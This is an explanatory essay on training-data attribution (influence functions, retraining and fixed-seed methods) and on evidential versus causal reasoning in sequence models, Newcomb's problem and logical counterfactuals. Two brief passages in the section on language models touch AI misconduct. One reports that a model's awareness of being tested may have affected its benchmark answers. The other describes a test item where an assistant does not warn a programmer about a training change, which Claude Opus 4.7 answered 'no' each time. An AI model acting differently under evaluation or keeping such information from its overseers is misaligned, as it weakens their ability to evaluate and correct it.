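Removing a training example would change a network's parameters, whereas patching an activation does not. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) ask how a model's predictions would change "if we did not have this training point".

The interventional approach is to remove a training example, retrain the model and check what it does. This procedure, called leave-one-out retraining, takes a full training run for each example. Koh and Liang trained one of their models on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, so testing every image would take 55,000 runs.

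A single retraining can also mislead, because training usually starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes three runs with identical settings but different random seeds, which taught a behaviour with strengths of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. If someone had removed an example before the second run, the fall from 1.0 to 0.4 would not have shown that the example mattered.

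In a causal model of training, the random seed is a background variable. Keeping the actual seed gives an answer about the particular model that was trained, while letting the seed vary gives a distribution of answers. This resembles the choice between replaying the original noise and drawing fresh noise for a sampled output.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of removing an example from the trained model alone. Let L(z, θ) be the loss, or error, of a model with parameters θ on example z, and let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples. The derivation has five steps:

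1. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise R, so the gradient ∇R(θ̂) is zero.
2. Give example z a little extra weight ε. The new parameters θ(ε) minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ). Setting ε to −1/n removes z.
3. The gradient is zero at the new minimum too, so ∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
4. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε at ε = 0. The result is H·dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R.
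5. Solve for dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), and multiply by −1/n to estimate the effect of removal.

The estimated parameters without z are therefore

θ̂ + (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

Suppose a lender predicts savings y as θ times income x, and fits θ to four records of income and savings: (20, 10), (20, 10), (40, 20) and (40, 40). With the loss ½(y − θx)², the best fit is θ̂ = 2,800 ÷ 4,000 = 0.7. If we ask what θ would have been without the last record, retraining on the other three gives θ = 0.5, which fits them exactly.

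For the estimate, the model predicts savings of 28 for the last record, which is 12 too low. The gradient is −40 × 12 = −480, and H is 4,000 ÷ 4 = 1,000. The estimated change is ¼ × (−480) ÷ 1,000 = −0.12, which gives θ = 0.58. The estimate has the right sign but is only 60 percent of the true change, because the last record contributes 40 percent of H and the formula doesn't adjust H for its removal.

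The error shrinks when each example is a small part of the data. With 100 copies of each record, removing one copy of (40, 40) changes θ by −0.001205, and the estimate is −0.0012. But removing all 100 copies changes θ by −0.2, while the 100 estimates add up to only −0.12. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns of a related problem in language models, where removing one sentence may have no measurable effect because similar sentences remain.

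The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. This holds for logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large parameters, where Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining. They also tested a small neural network that violated both assumptions, and the estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. However, they retrained that network starting from its trained parameters, which tends to keep the new model close to the old one.

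### What the estimates measure in neural networks

Later tests found much worse agreement when networks were retrained from scratch. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) changed how researchers interpret this failure in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* For each network, they removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured the change in test loss. The table shows how the influence estimates correlated with three versions of that change for four networks trained on images of handwritten digits.

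| Network | Retraining from the original starting parameters | Further training from the trained parameters | Proximal objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The retraining in the first column used the original starting parameters and repeated the original order of the data, so different seeds cannot explain the poor match. The proximal objective in the last column starts from the trained parameters θˢ and chooses new parameters θ to minimise

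average D(new prediction, old prediction) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data, measured by the Bregman divergence D. The second rewards a higher loss on the removed example, with ε = 1/n. The third penalises changes to the parameters.

This is in effect a closeness condition, since the objective favours models that differ little from the trained one, just as a similarity ordering favours worlds that differ little from the actual one. The objective has the same form as the search that Wachter and colleagues use for inputs. Researchers originally added the damping term λ, which is part of this measure of closeness, because H often has no inverse in a neural network.

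In the savings example with λ = 1,000, the proximal answer is θ = 0.625. The influence estimate with the same damping is 0.64, while retraining still gives 0.5. The estimate is therefore quite accurate for the proximal question but poor for the retraining question.

Bae and colleagues divide the gap between estimates and retraining into five parts. Three come from the change of question:

- Influence functions start from the trained parameters, and a network can have many minima.
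- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- Training often stops before it reaches a minimum, so retraining for longer also shows the effect of extra training.

The other two are real errors, which come from approximating a curved response with a straight line and from computing H⁻¹ only approximately. In a small language model, the three differences in the question changed the network's outputs by average distances of 57.9, 30.8 and 61.7, while the two errors changed them by 5.0 and 3.3. For logistic regression, all five distances were zero to three decimal places.

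Bae and colleagues built the objective from the approximations that influence functions already make, so the high correlations do not show that people meant to ask the proximal question. For LeNet, the ranking of examples was also less reliable than it appears from the table, with a rank correlation of 0.52. They argue that the proximal question still serves many practical purposes, such as finding wrong labels.

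Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, extend the point to other methods. They argue that a question about influence has no definite answer until someone specifies the behaviour to measure, the change to the example and the training process that follows. They tested this on a logistic regression model that classifies pictures of clothes, where they could calculate the effects accurately. Removing examples and giving them extra weight produced different rankings of the examples by influence. Rankings based on one further step of training were almost unrelated to those based on training to a new minimum.

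### One training run or many

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) study the whole distribution over training runs. They define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of outputs from training with and without it. They can compare the two distributions by average, by variance, or by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

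These measures can give different answers about which example matters most. In a small artificial task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing a different point barely moved the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset has a tiny effect, so it takes many training runs to separate that effect from the effect of the random seed. This explains some poor correlations, though not those in the table above.

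Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured the noise by training models repeatedly on different random subsets of their data. They divided the variance due to the seed by the variance due to the choice of subset. The median ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.19 for a BERT language model that judges whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 for GPT-2. If v is this ratio and a researcher averages R runs per subset, a method that predicts the true average perfectly will still have a correlation of only

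1 / √(1 + v/R)

with the measured results. For the image classifier this is 0.48 with one run and 0.77 with five. A low score can therefore reflect noisy retraining and not a bad method. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

Fixing the seed removes the noise. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, and ask how this specific model would have turned out with different data. Their method works backwards through every step of training to calculate exactly how the final output responds to the weight on each example. The inverse-Hessian formula uses only the end point of training.

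Ilyas and Engstrom tested predictions of the loss after removing a random 1 percent of the data and retraining with the same seed. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset), where existing methods did no better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to existing methods, which Ilyas and Engstrom describe as predicting averages over seeds. Still, the results show that a fixed-seed counterfactual can be predictable even for a neural network.

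MAGIC becomes less accurate when more of the training data is removed, for instance 20 percent, because it extrapolates linearly. Explaining each output also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to reduce this computation when there are many outputs.

The two kinds of calculation can converge. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on training, differentiating through a long run gives the inverse-Hessian formula plus a part that the formula cannot capture. Their proof does not require the loss to have a single minimum. In a test on predicting concrete strength, the two sets of predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

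Even with the random seed fixed, a counterfactual about training data can be ambiguous when a model generates its own data. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model learns from its own attempts at a task. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that removing one of these experiences changes what the model does next, and so changes the data it later learns from. Anyone asking what would happen without that experience therefore has to specify whether the later data stay fixed or change too.

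### Evidence from language models

Retraining a large language model even once to check an estimate is usually too expensive. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) therefore explicitly adopted the proximal question and applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings it tested.

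More recent work has checked the estimates against retraining on small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used 270 retrained language models of 67 million parameters, each missing a different group of sentences, to validate a study of how models learn grammar. According to the paper, this validation does not mean the scores predict the size of retraining's effect. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models like GPT-2 on controlled selections of text, so they knew which examples contained the relevant grammar or facts. The examples that influence functions ranked highly were relevant on average, but some did not contain the target property.

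*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a standard keyword-matching method beats gradient-based attribution on some benchmarks and does worse on others. Many of these benchmarks test whether a method finds documents that state a fact, not whether the model would have known the fact without training on them.

### Deletion, liability, debugging and explanation

A person who asks a company to delete their record from a model presumably wants a model that the record has not influenced. Retraining without the record achieves this with any random seed, but the proximal answer does not, and in the savings example it still reflects part of the deleted record.

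Liability usually concerns one model and one output. If a developer kept the seed, data and code, they can retrain with the same seed but without a given document to see whether that model would still have produced the harmful output. Without those records, only the distribution of outcomes across training runs is available. Suppose 90 percent of runs with the document produce the output and 20 percent of runs without it do. If a model trained with the document produced the output, the probability that it would not have done so without the document is between 78 and 89 percent, depending on how often the same seed produces the output in both cases. If the training data contained two copies of the document, the answer also depends on whether one or both are removed.

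Debugging needs much less precision, because an engineer can inspect the suspicious examples before fixing them. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 children from a dataset of diabetic patients, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted to hospital. A model trained on this data to predict readmission made many mistakes about children. For one such mistake, influence functions scored those four children as 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Bae and colleagues assigned random labels to 10 percent of the images in a dataset, and checking the 20 percent with the highest proximal scores found more than 80 percent of the wrong labels.

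Someone who wants to understand one trained model can reasonably use either the fixed-seed or the proximal reading. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that retraining averaged over many runs is not the only standard for explaining a particular model. The fixed-seed reading describes how the example affected the model's training, and the proximal reading describes a nearby model that fits the example less well. The proximal reading is more useful when training is very sensitive to small changes. Ilyas and Engstrom note that, in many standard training procedures, slightly changing an example's weight can have erratic effects. In those cases, a fixed-seed answer would be true of that run but might reveal little about what the model had learned from the example.

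## Whether a model should treat its own actions as evidence or as interventions

An engineer who deletes a document and retrains a model acts on that model from outside, but a model that chooses its own actions has to work out what would follow from each of them. We can read "if I do a" as evidence and ask what else is probably true given that the action is taken, or we can read it as an intervention, do(a), and consider only the action's effects.

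Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a lawn sprinkler. The time of year affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both of these affect how slippery the pavement is. Seeing that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes is evidence about the season, and so about the rain, but deciding to run it for ten minutes is not. The joint probability of season t, running time d, rain r and slipperiness s is

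p(t) p(d | t) p(r | t) p(s | d, r).

Conditioning on d keeps the factor p(d | t), which links the running time to the season. Intervening on d removes it.

Each reading has its own theory of rational choice. If u(o) is the value of outcome o, the best action is the one that maximises

- Σ P(o | a) u(o), according to evidential decision theory;
- Σ P(o | do(a)) u(o), according to causal decision theory.

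The second formula expresses causal decision theory in the notation of causal models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the theory more generally as one on which the dependence of outcomes on acts is "causal rather than merely evidential".

### Newcomb's problem

The two theories agree about most everyday choices. They disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in a 1969 paper. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player can take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor has already guessed the player's choice, and put the million in box B only if it guessed that the player would take box B alone.

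| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice the player makes. Given that the player takes B alone, the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that the player takes both, it is $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking B alone, as it would for any accuracy above 50.05 percent.

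Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already in box B. If B is full with probability q, taking B alone has an expected value of $1,000,000q, and taking both has an expected value $1,000 higher, whatever q is.

The best argument for taking one box is that, if thousands of people play, those who do so go home with about $990,000 on average and those who take both with about $11,000. Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewards a certain kind of person, and that nobody can become that kind of person after the predictor has filled the boxes. A friend who could see inside box B would advise taking both boxes, whether B was full or empty.

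Dominance arguments like the friend's do not always work. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that not studying is more enjoyable whether they pass or fail the exam. The argument fails because studying affects whether the student passes. A dominance argument works only if the possibilities are independent of the choice. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of box B are causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent of it. Two-boxers think causal independence is enough for the dominance argument, and one-boxers disagree.

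Evidential decision theory has its own awkward case, the Smoking Lesion. A genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, and smoking is harmless. Since smoking is evidence of the lesion, the theory seems to imply that people should give up a harmless pleasure just to gain evidence that they don't have the lesion. Its defenders answer that people already know how strongly they want to smoke, and that once they take this desire into account, smoking gives them no further evidence about the lesion.

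Both sides can also describe their disagreement using counterfactuals. Someone who took both boxes and found only $1,000 may wonder what would have happened if they had taken only box B. On the interventional view, box B would still have been empty. On the backtracking view, the player would have chosen differently because of an earlier difference in character. The predictor would probably have noticed that difference, so box B would probably have been full.

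### Self-delusion in sequence models

The same choice between readings arises in sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a record from all the earlier ones. To make such a model act, a program samples one action at a time from it and adds each to the record, as with a chatbot's tokens. By default, the model receives its own actions in the same form as the rest of the record and conditions on all of it.

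*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game called prize-or-frog to show what goes wrong. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A demonstrator knows the prize's location, θ, and always opens that box. The model learns from records of which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside, but the records do not include θ.

When the model plays, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks each box with probability 0.5. But in every record, the demonstrator opened the box with the prize. After picking either box, the model therefore predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the real chance is 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

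The demonstrators need not be perfect for this to happen. If they open the prize box 90 percent of the time, a model that picks box 1 at random and then conditions on its choice calculates

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, although the model has learned nothing about the boxes. After the model acts and makes an observation o, the two readings give

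p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) p(a | θ) p(o | θ, a)

p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) p(o | θ, a).

The two treatments differ only in the factor p(a | θ), the probability that a demonstrator would have taken this action if θ were true. A demonstrator's action is good evidence because it depends on θ, but the model's own action doesn't, so the model should leave the factor out, just as p(d | t) drops out when someone turns on the sprinkler.

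Opening the box would correct this mistake at once, but weaker evidence might not. Suppose the model points at box 1 without opening it, then receives a hint that the prize is in box 2. If such hints are right three times in four, the probability that the prize is in box 1 should fall to 0.25. But if the model also counts its own pointing as evidence, it will assign box 1 a probability of 0.75 and stay with it.

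Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer task with five slot machines. The best machine paid 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The demonstrator pulled the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The researchers ran each version of the model three times, for 20 rounds each time. When the model conditioned on its own actions, it settled on the best machine once and on a wrong machine twice. In one run it pulled machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, though only five rounds paid. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it tried more machines early on and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of each run.

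Three short runs are weak evidence, but the probabilities explain the pattern. A demonstrator is six times as likely to pull a machine if it is the best one, so conditioning on a pull multiplies the odds that the machine is best by 6. A loss should cut those odds to a third. Together they double the odds, so the model assigns a machine a higher probability of being best after each losing pull.

Language models face the same problem. A person who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has usually seen the menu. A language model may guess that sentence and then predict the next words as if someone who had seen the menu had written it. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that offers cheeseburgers again each time a customer corrects it to tacos. They expect the error to be small when the conversation already reveals most of what the writer would know, and potentially large when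 it doesn't. If a developer later trains the model on its own text, the training will reinforce its mistakes.

In self-delusion, the model mistakenly applies the demonstrators' correlation to its own choices, where it doesn't hold. This is not an objection to evidential decision theory. Someone who follows that theory and picks a box by tossing a coin will also say that the chance of a prize is 0.5, because coin tosses are not correlated with prizes. In Newcomb's problem, the player's own choice is correlated with the prediction, so pointing out the model's mistake does not settle whether to take one box.

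### Teaching a model to discount its own choices

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is a training method called counterfactual teaching. Each action takes three steps:

1. The model predicts what the demonstrator would do and samples its own action from that prediction.
2. A demonstrator who knows θ reveals what they would have done at this point. The training penalty depends on how much probability the model gave to that action, not on the action it took.
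3. The model's own action goes into the record, and the environment responds to it.

The model trains on observations in the usual way. The actions in these records add no information about θ beyond the model's earlier observations, so it learns not to use them as evidence. With enough training, its predictions approach P(next action | do(past actions), past observations). Sampling from them amounts to Thompson sampling, a standard strategy in which an agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.

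The method needs a demonstrator who can respond to whatever the model does. Recordings are not enough, because if a recording shows box 1 being picked and the model picks box 2, the recording does not show what happens next. Another recording that starts with box 2 may come from a game with the prize in a different place. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem and thought it would require assumptions about what the recordings leave out.

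Conditioning is harmless when there is no hidden confounder, an unseen variable that affects both the demonstrators' actions and the outcomes. If the boxes were glass, the model would observe θ directly, and P(o | θ, a) would equal P(o | θ, do(a)). The direction of causation also matters. If the host put the prize in whichever box the player chose, the choice would determine θ, the prize's location, so even an intervention should change the model's probability for θ.

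### Policies that ask for success

A second way to get actions from a sequence model is to condition on the result. The model trains on records of situations, actions and the total reward that followed, called the return. The user then specifies a high return, and the model predicts the action that would go with it. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) points out that even a bad attempt is a perfect example of how to get the return it got, so ordinary supervised learning can use all the data. The best-known version is the Decision Transformer (2021). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a much smaller network without a transformer matched it on most of the simulated movement tasks in a set, which suggests that the Decision Transformer's success came from conditioning on returns.

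This method fails when returns depend on luck. If half of the records show a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and the other half show a safe option that returns 50, then every record with a return of 100 is a gamble. A policy that conditions on a return of 100 will therefore gamble every time, and its average return will be 10 instead of the 50 it would get from the safe option. More data won't help, since the policy has correctly learned which action comes before a return of 100.

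The policy makes this mistake by using the probability of the gamble given a win, which is 1. Both decision theories use the probability of winning given the gamble, which is 0.1, and choose the safe 50.

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) diagnosed the problem and proved that, with unlimited data, a policy trained this way reliably reaches a goal if and only if knowing that an attempt reached the goal does not change the probabilities of the environment's responses. A return of 100 fails this test because the gamble always wins in the records that reached it.

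Their correction, ESPER, sorts the records into groups and conditions the policy on a group's average return instead of each record's own return. One network assigns the group labels, and a second uses them to help predict the environment's next state. The first network is trained to make the labels useless for that prediction but still useful for predicting actions, so that the groups reflect what the agent did and not how lucky it was. In the example above, the gambles average 10 and the safe choices average 50, so asking for 50 produces the safe choice.

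Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with CQL, which estimates the expected return of each action. The best possible average score on each task is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, against an opponent that plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

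*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) argues that grouping records doesn't solve the problem, because the groups can still contain information about chance events that the policy can't reproduce. Its method conditions on a learned summary of the future that aims to separate what the agent controls from what it doesn't. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) makes the separation explicit by dividing each return into the average return, the effect of the agent's actions and the effect of chance. In the gambling example, the average return is 30, so a winning gamble's return of 100 is 30, minus 20 for choosing the gamble, plus 90 for luck.

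Other researchers have examined how well the original method works. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) concludes that the method is unlikely to be a general solution but is promising in deterministic settings with high-quality data. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) is more favourable. It attributes the failures to a mismatch between what counts as success and what the user wants, and shows that when the two match, conditioning on success improves a policy cautiously.

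The gamble also illustrates this if each record counts as a success with a probability equal to its return divided by 100. The gamble then succeeds 10 percent of the time and the safe option 50 percent. A policy that conditions on success takes the safe option five times in six, and its average return rises from 30 to about 43. This approach is still too cautious, because conditioning would hardly change the policy if the two options had almost the same chance of success.

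### What reinforcement learning changes

Standard reinforcement learning avoids self-delusion. As Ortega and colleagues point out, it places the agent outside the probabilistic model, so an action selects which probabilities apply and is never evidence about θ. Methods that estimate average returns also avoid the gambling error, because they count losing gambles as well as winning ones.

A chatbot usually learns first from human text and then from reinforcement learning on its own replies. The first stage rewards it for treating earlier text as the work of a knowledgeable author. The second can correct this habit where it leads to low-scoring replies, so the correction probably depends on whether the scoring detects the errors.

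Reinforcement learning may also affect which decision theory a model favours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions an argument that reinforcement learning encourages causal decision theory, because many algorithms select actions that cause high reward. The effect depends on the training set-up. If a developer fills Newcomb's boxes once and then samples many attempts, the attempts that take both boxes earn $1,000 more than the others, and training reinforces them. If an accurate predictor fills the boxes separately for each attempt, the attempts that take one box earn far more, and training reinforces those.

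### What language models say about Newcomb-like problems

The main evidence on language models' views comes from DTBench, a dataset of multiple-choice questions that the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to Epoch AI, it now has 407 capability questions, which have correct answers, and 130 attitude questions, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Random guessing would get 40 percent of the capability questions right. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 got 98 percent right, so the best models can almost always work out what each theory recommends.

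The attitude questions are harder to interpret because the dataset only labels answers as evidential or causal. Mythos 5 often reasoned in terms of functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor can also run. Anthropic found, as earlier research had, that its models with higher scores on the capability questions more often chose the answers favoured by evidential decision theory. Giving a model more computation for reasoning raised both its capability score and its share of evidential answers.

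In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 it concluded that this matched the evidential answer, and it chose that answer every time. In the other 12 it concluded that functional and causal decision theory gave the same answer and evidential decision theory a different one, and it chose the functional and causal answer 10 times. Anthropic therefore suggests that the trend may be towards functional rather than evidential decision theory, but adds that the model's awareness of being tested may have contributed.

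In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier system card, members of the team behind the dataset agree that the dataset can hardly separate the two theories, because they almost always give the same answer to its questions. The team members also say that some attitude questions partly measure other things. One such question describes an AI assistant who notices that a training program will make an agent behave more in line with causal decision theory, and asks whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 said no in all four attempts. This counts as a causal answer, although a model could give it for reasons unrelated to either theory.

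*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, asked seven chatbots for their personal answers. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, the most common answer was to take both, at about 39 percent. The six chatbots that answered the Smoking Lesion question chose to smoke. These answers fit functional decision theory, but they also fit evidential decision theory if its defenders are right that, once you know you want to smoke, smoking is no further evidence that you have the lesion.

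The test then reduced the million to $1,001, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes. Switching is consistent with evidential decision theory because, with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, taking one box is now worth about $991 and taking both is worth about $1,010. Grok 4 calculated nearly the same figures and still took one box. The test used only a few prompts, and the models' stated confidence changed with the wording.

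None of these answers shows how a model treats its own actions while it is working. A model could explain the prize-or-frog game correctly and still treat one of its own guesses as fact later in the same reply. Testing for this would mean planting a random guess in the model's earlier output and measuring whether its later predictions shift towards that guess.

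## What a deterministic agent means by "if I acted otherwise"

A player in Newcomb's problem compares what would follow from taking one box with what would follow from taking both, but will do only one. If the player is a deterministic program with a fixed input, its choice is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers. Supposing that it chose otherwise means supposing that a calculation has a different result. A counterfactual whose antecedent contradicts a mathematical fact in this way is called a logical counterfactual.

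The loan classifier rejects an application with an income of 40 and savings of 25. "Had the application read (50, 25), the classifier would have approved" concerns a different input, and anyone can check it by running the program. "Had the classifier approved (40, 25)" describes the same rule giving a different answer to the same numbers, which is a contradiction. An outsider can avoid the contradiction by supposing that someone overruled the classifier, which is in effect an intervention on its output. A program that is deciding what to do can safely reason this way about its own action only if nothing else depends on the calculation it is carrying out.

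### Impossible antecedents

On Lewis's account, every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is trivially true. Suppose a deterministic program is offered either $5 or $10 and takes the $5. If taking the $10 is impossible for it, then "If it had taken the $10, it would have had $10" and "If it had taken the $10, it would have had nothing" are both true. The program therefore couldn't use such counterfactuals to work out which option was better.

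Counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are also known as counterpossibles, and Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues that some of them are false. The examples come from the theory of computation. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Nor can an algorithm solve the validity problem, which is to determine whether any given sentence of predicate logic is logically valid. The same goes for determining which sentences of arithmetic are true. Yet Jenny holds that the first of these counterpossibles is true and the second is false:

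- If an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could also solve the halting problem.
- If an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could also determine which sentences of arithmetic are true.

Mathematicians prove such results by imagining a computer with an "oracle", a device that correctly answers any question about validity. That computer could work out which programs halt, but not which sentences of arithmetic are true. One textbook introduces the field with the question "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?" If every counterpossible were true, the answer would always be "everything", so the field would have nothing to study.

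The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the orthodox view for its theoretical virtues and explains ordinary speakers' contrary judgements as errors. A defender could also say that mathematicians only mean that one statement logically implies another. Jenny replies that adding a condition to the antecedent can never make a logical implication false, but it can make the mathematicians' counterfactuals false. For example, it is true that arithmetical truth would still be unsolvable if the validity problem were solvable, but false that it would still be unsolvable if both were solvable. Stalnaker's example of the soaked match follows the same pattern. *The counterpossibles of science* is more critical of the argument from mathematical practice.

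To make room for false counterpossibles, Jenny adds impossible worlds to Lewis's ranking. Such a world can't include everything that follows logically from what is true in it, because everything follows from a contradiction. Any account that uses impossible worlds therefore needs to specify which consequences to keep. Jenny can take these from the theory of computation, which already determines which problems would become solvable if a given other problem were. A program working out what would happen if it took the $10 has no such theory to rely on.

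### The five-and-ten problem

Because a program doesn't know its choice in advance, it could look for ordinary logical proofs of what each action yields instead of using counterfactuals. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this can go wrong even in a very simple choice.

Let A be the amount the program takes and U the amount it ends up with, so that U always equals A. The program has access to its own code and to the rule for U. It searches for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form

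(if A = 5, then U = x) and (if A = 10, then U = y),

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

It seems that no such proof could exist, because the $10 is obviously better. But let P be the sentence "(if A = 5, then U = 5) and (if A = 10, then U = 0)", and write □P for "P is provable". The argument then runs as follows:

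1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The program will then find a proof that makes it take the $5, because 5 is greater than 0. So A = 5.
3. U equals A, so U = 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. A is not 10. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false antecedent is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The program's logic can prove this, since steps 1 to 4 use only the code and the rule for U. In symbols, □(□P → P).
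6. Löb's theorem states that □(□P → P) → □P. In words, if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P.
7. So P is provable. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem says that a system like this one can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true" only for sentences it can already prove. This is surprising because one might expect a trustworthy system to be able to prove it for every sentence. The program's search has a time limit, but the argument still works if the limit is long enough.

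Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. P is true, so further checking would not reveal an error, and the program never takes the $10, which would show what it is worth. The program mistakenly treats "if A = 10, then U = 0", which is true only because A is not 10, as a description of what taking the $10 would lead to.

The same theorem can also lead to a good result, mutual cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that read each other's code and decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. If it is provable that both cooperate, both will find the proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that both cooperate, so they do.

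### Attempts to block the spurious proof

The program above takes the $5 whenever it finds a suitable proof and the $10 only by default. A fairer program would search through proofs about the two actions from shortest to longest and act on the first one it found. It would take the $10, because there is a very short proof that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields $10. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that this depends on how easy U is to predict. If a complicated but equivalent rule replaces the one for U, the proof that favors the $10 gets longer, while the spurious proof barely does.

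Another remedy is a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". The program first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. A consistent logic then can't prove that A is not 10, because the program would take the $10 and the logic could prove that too, which would be a contradiction. The rule also blocks step 2 above. The logic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out that the program will find a proof that A is not 10 and take the $10. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* concludes that for one class of simple proof-searching agents, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best choice.

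*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a method with a similar safeguard. The agent considers the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with $10 and can prove that taking the $10 yields $10. If its logic is consistent, it can't prove that taking the $5 yields $10, because finding that proof would lead it to take the $5 and get $5.

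These safeguards stop a program from ruling out its own options, but they don't specify what an untaken action would have led to. If a logic can't prove that A is not 10, some mathematical structure satisfies all its axioms and has A equal to 10. Such structures can serve as impossible worlds. But in some of them, the program takes the $10 only because it has "proved" that it won't, so they are an odd basis for judging the value of taking the $10.

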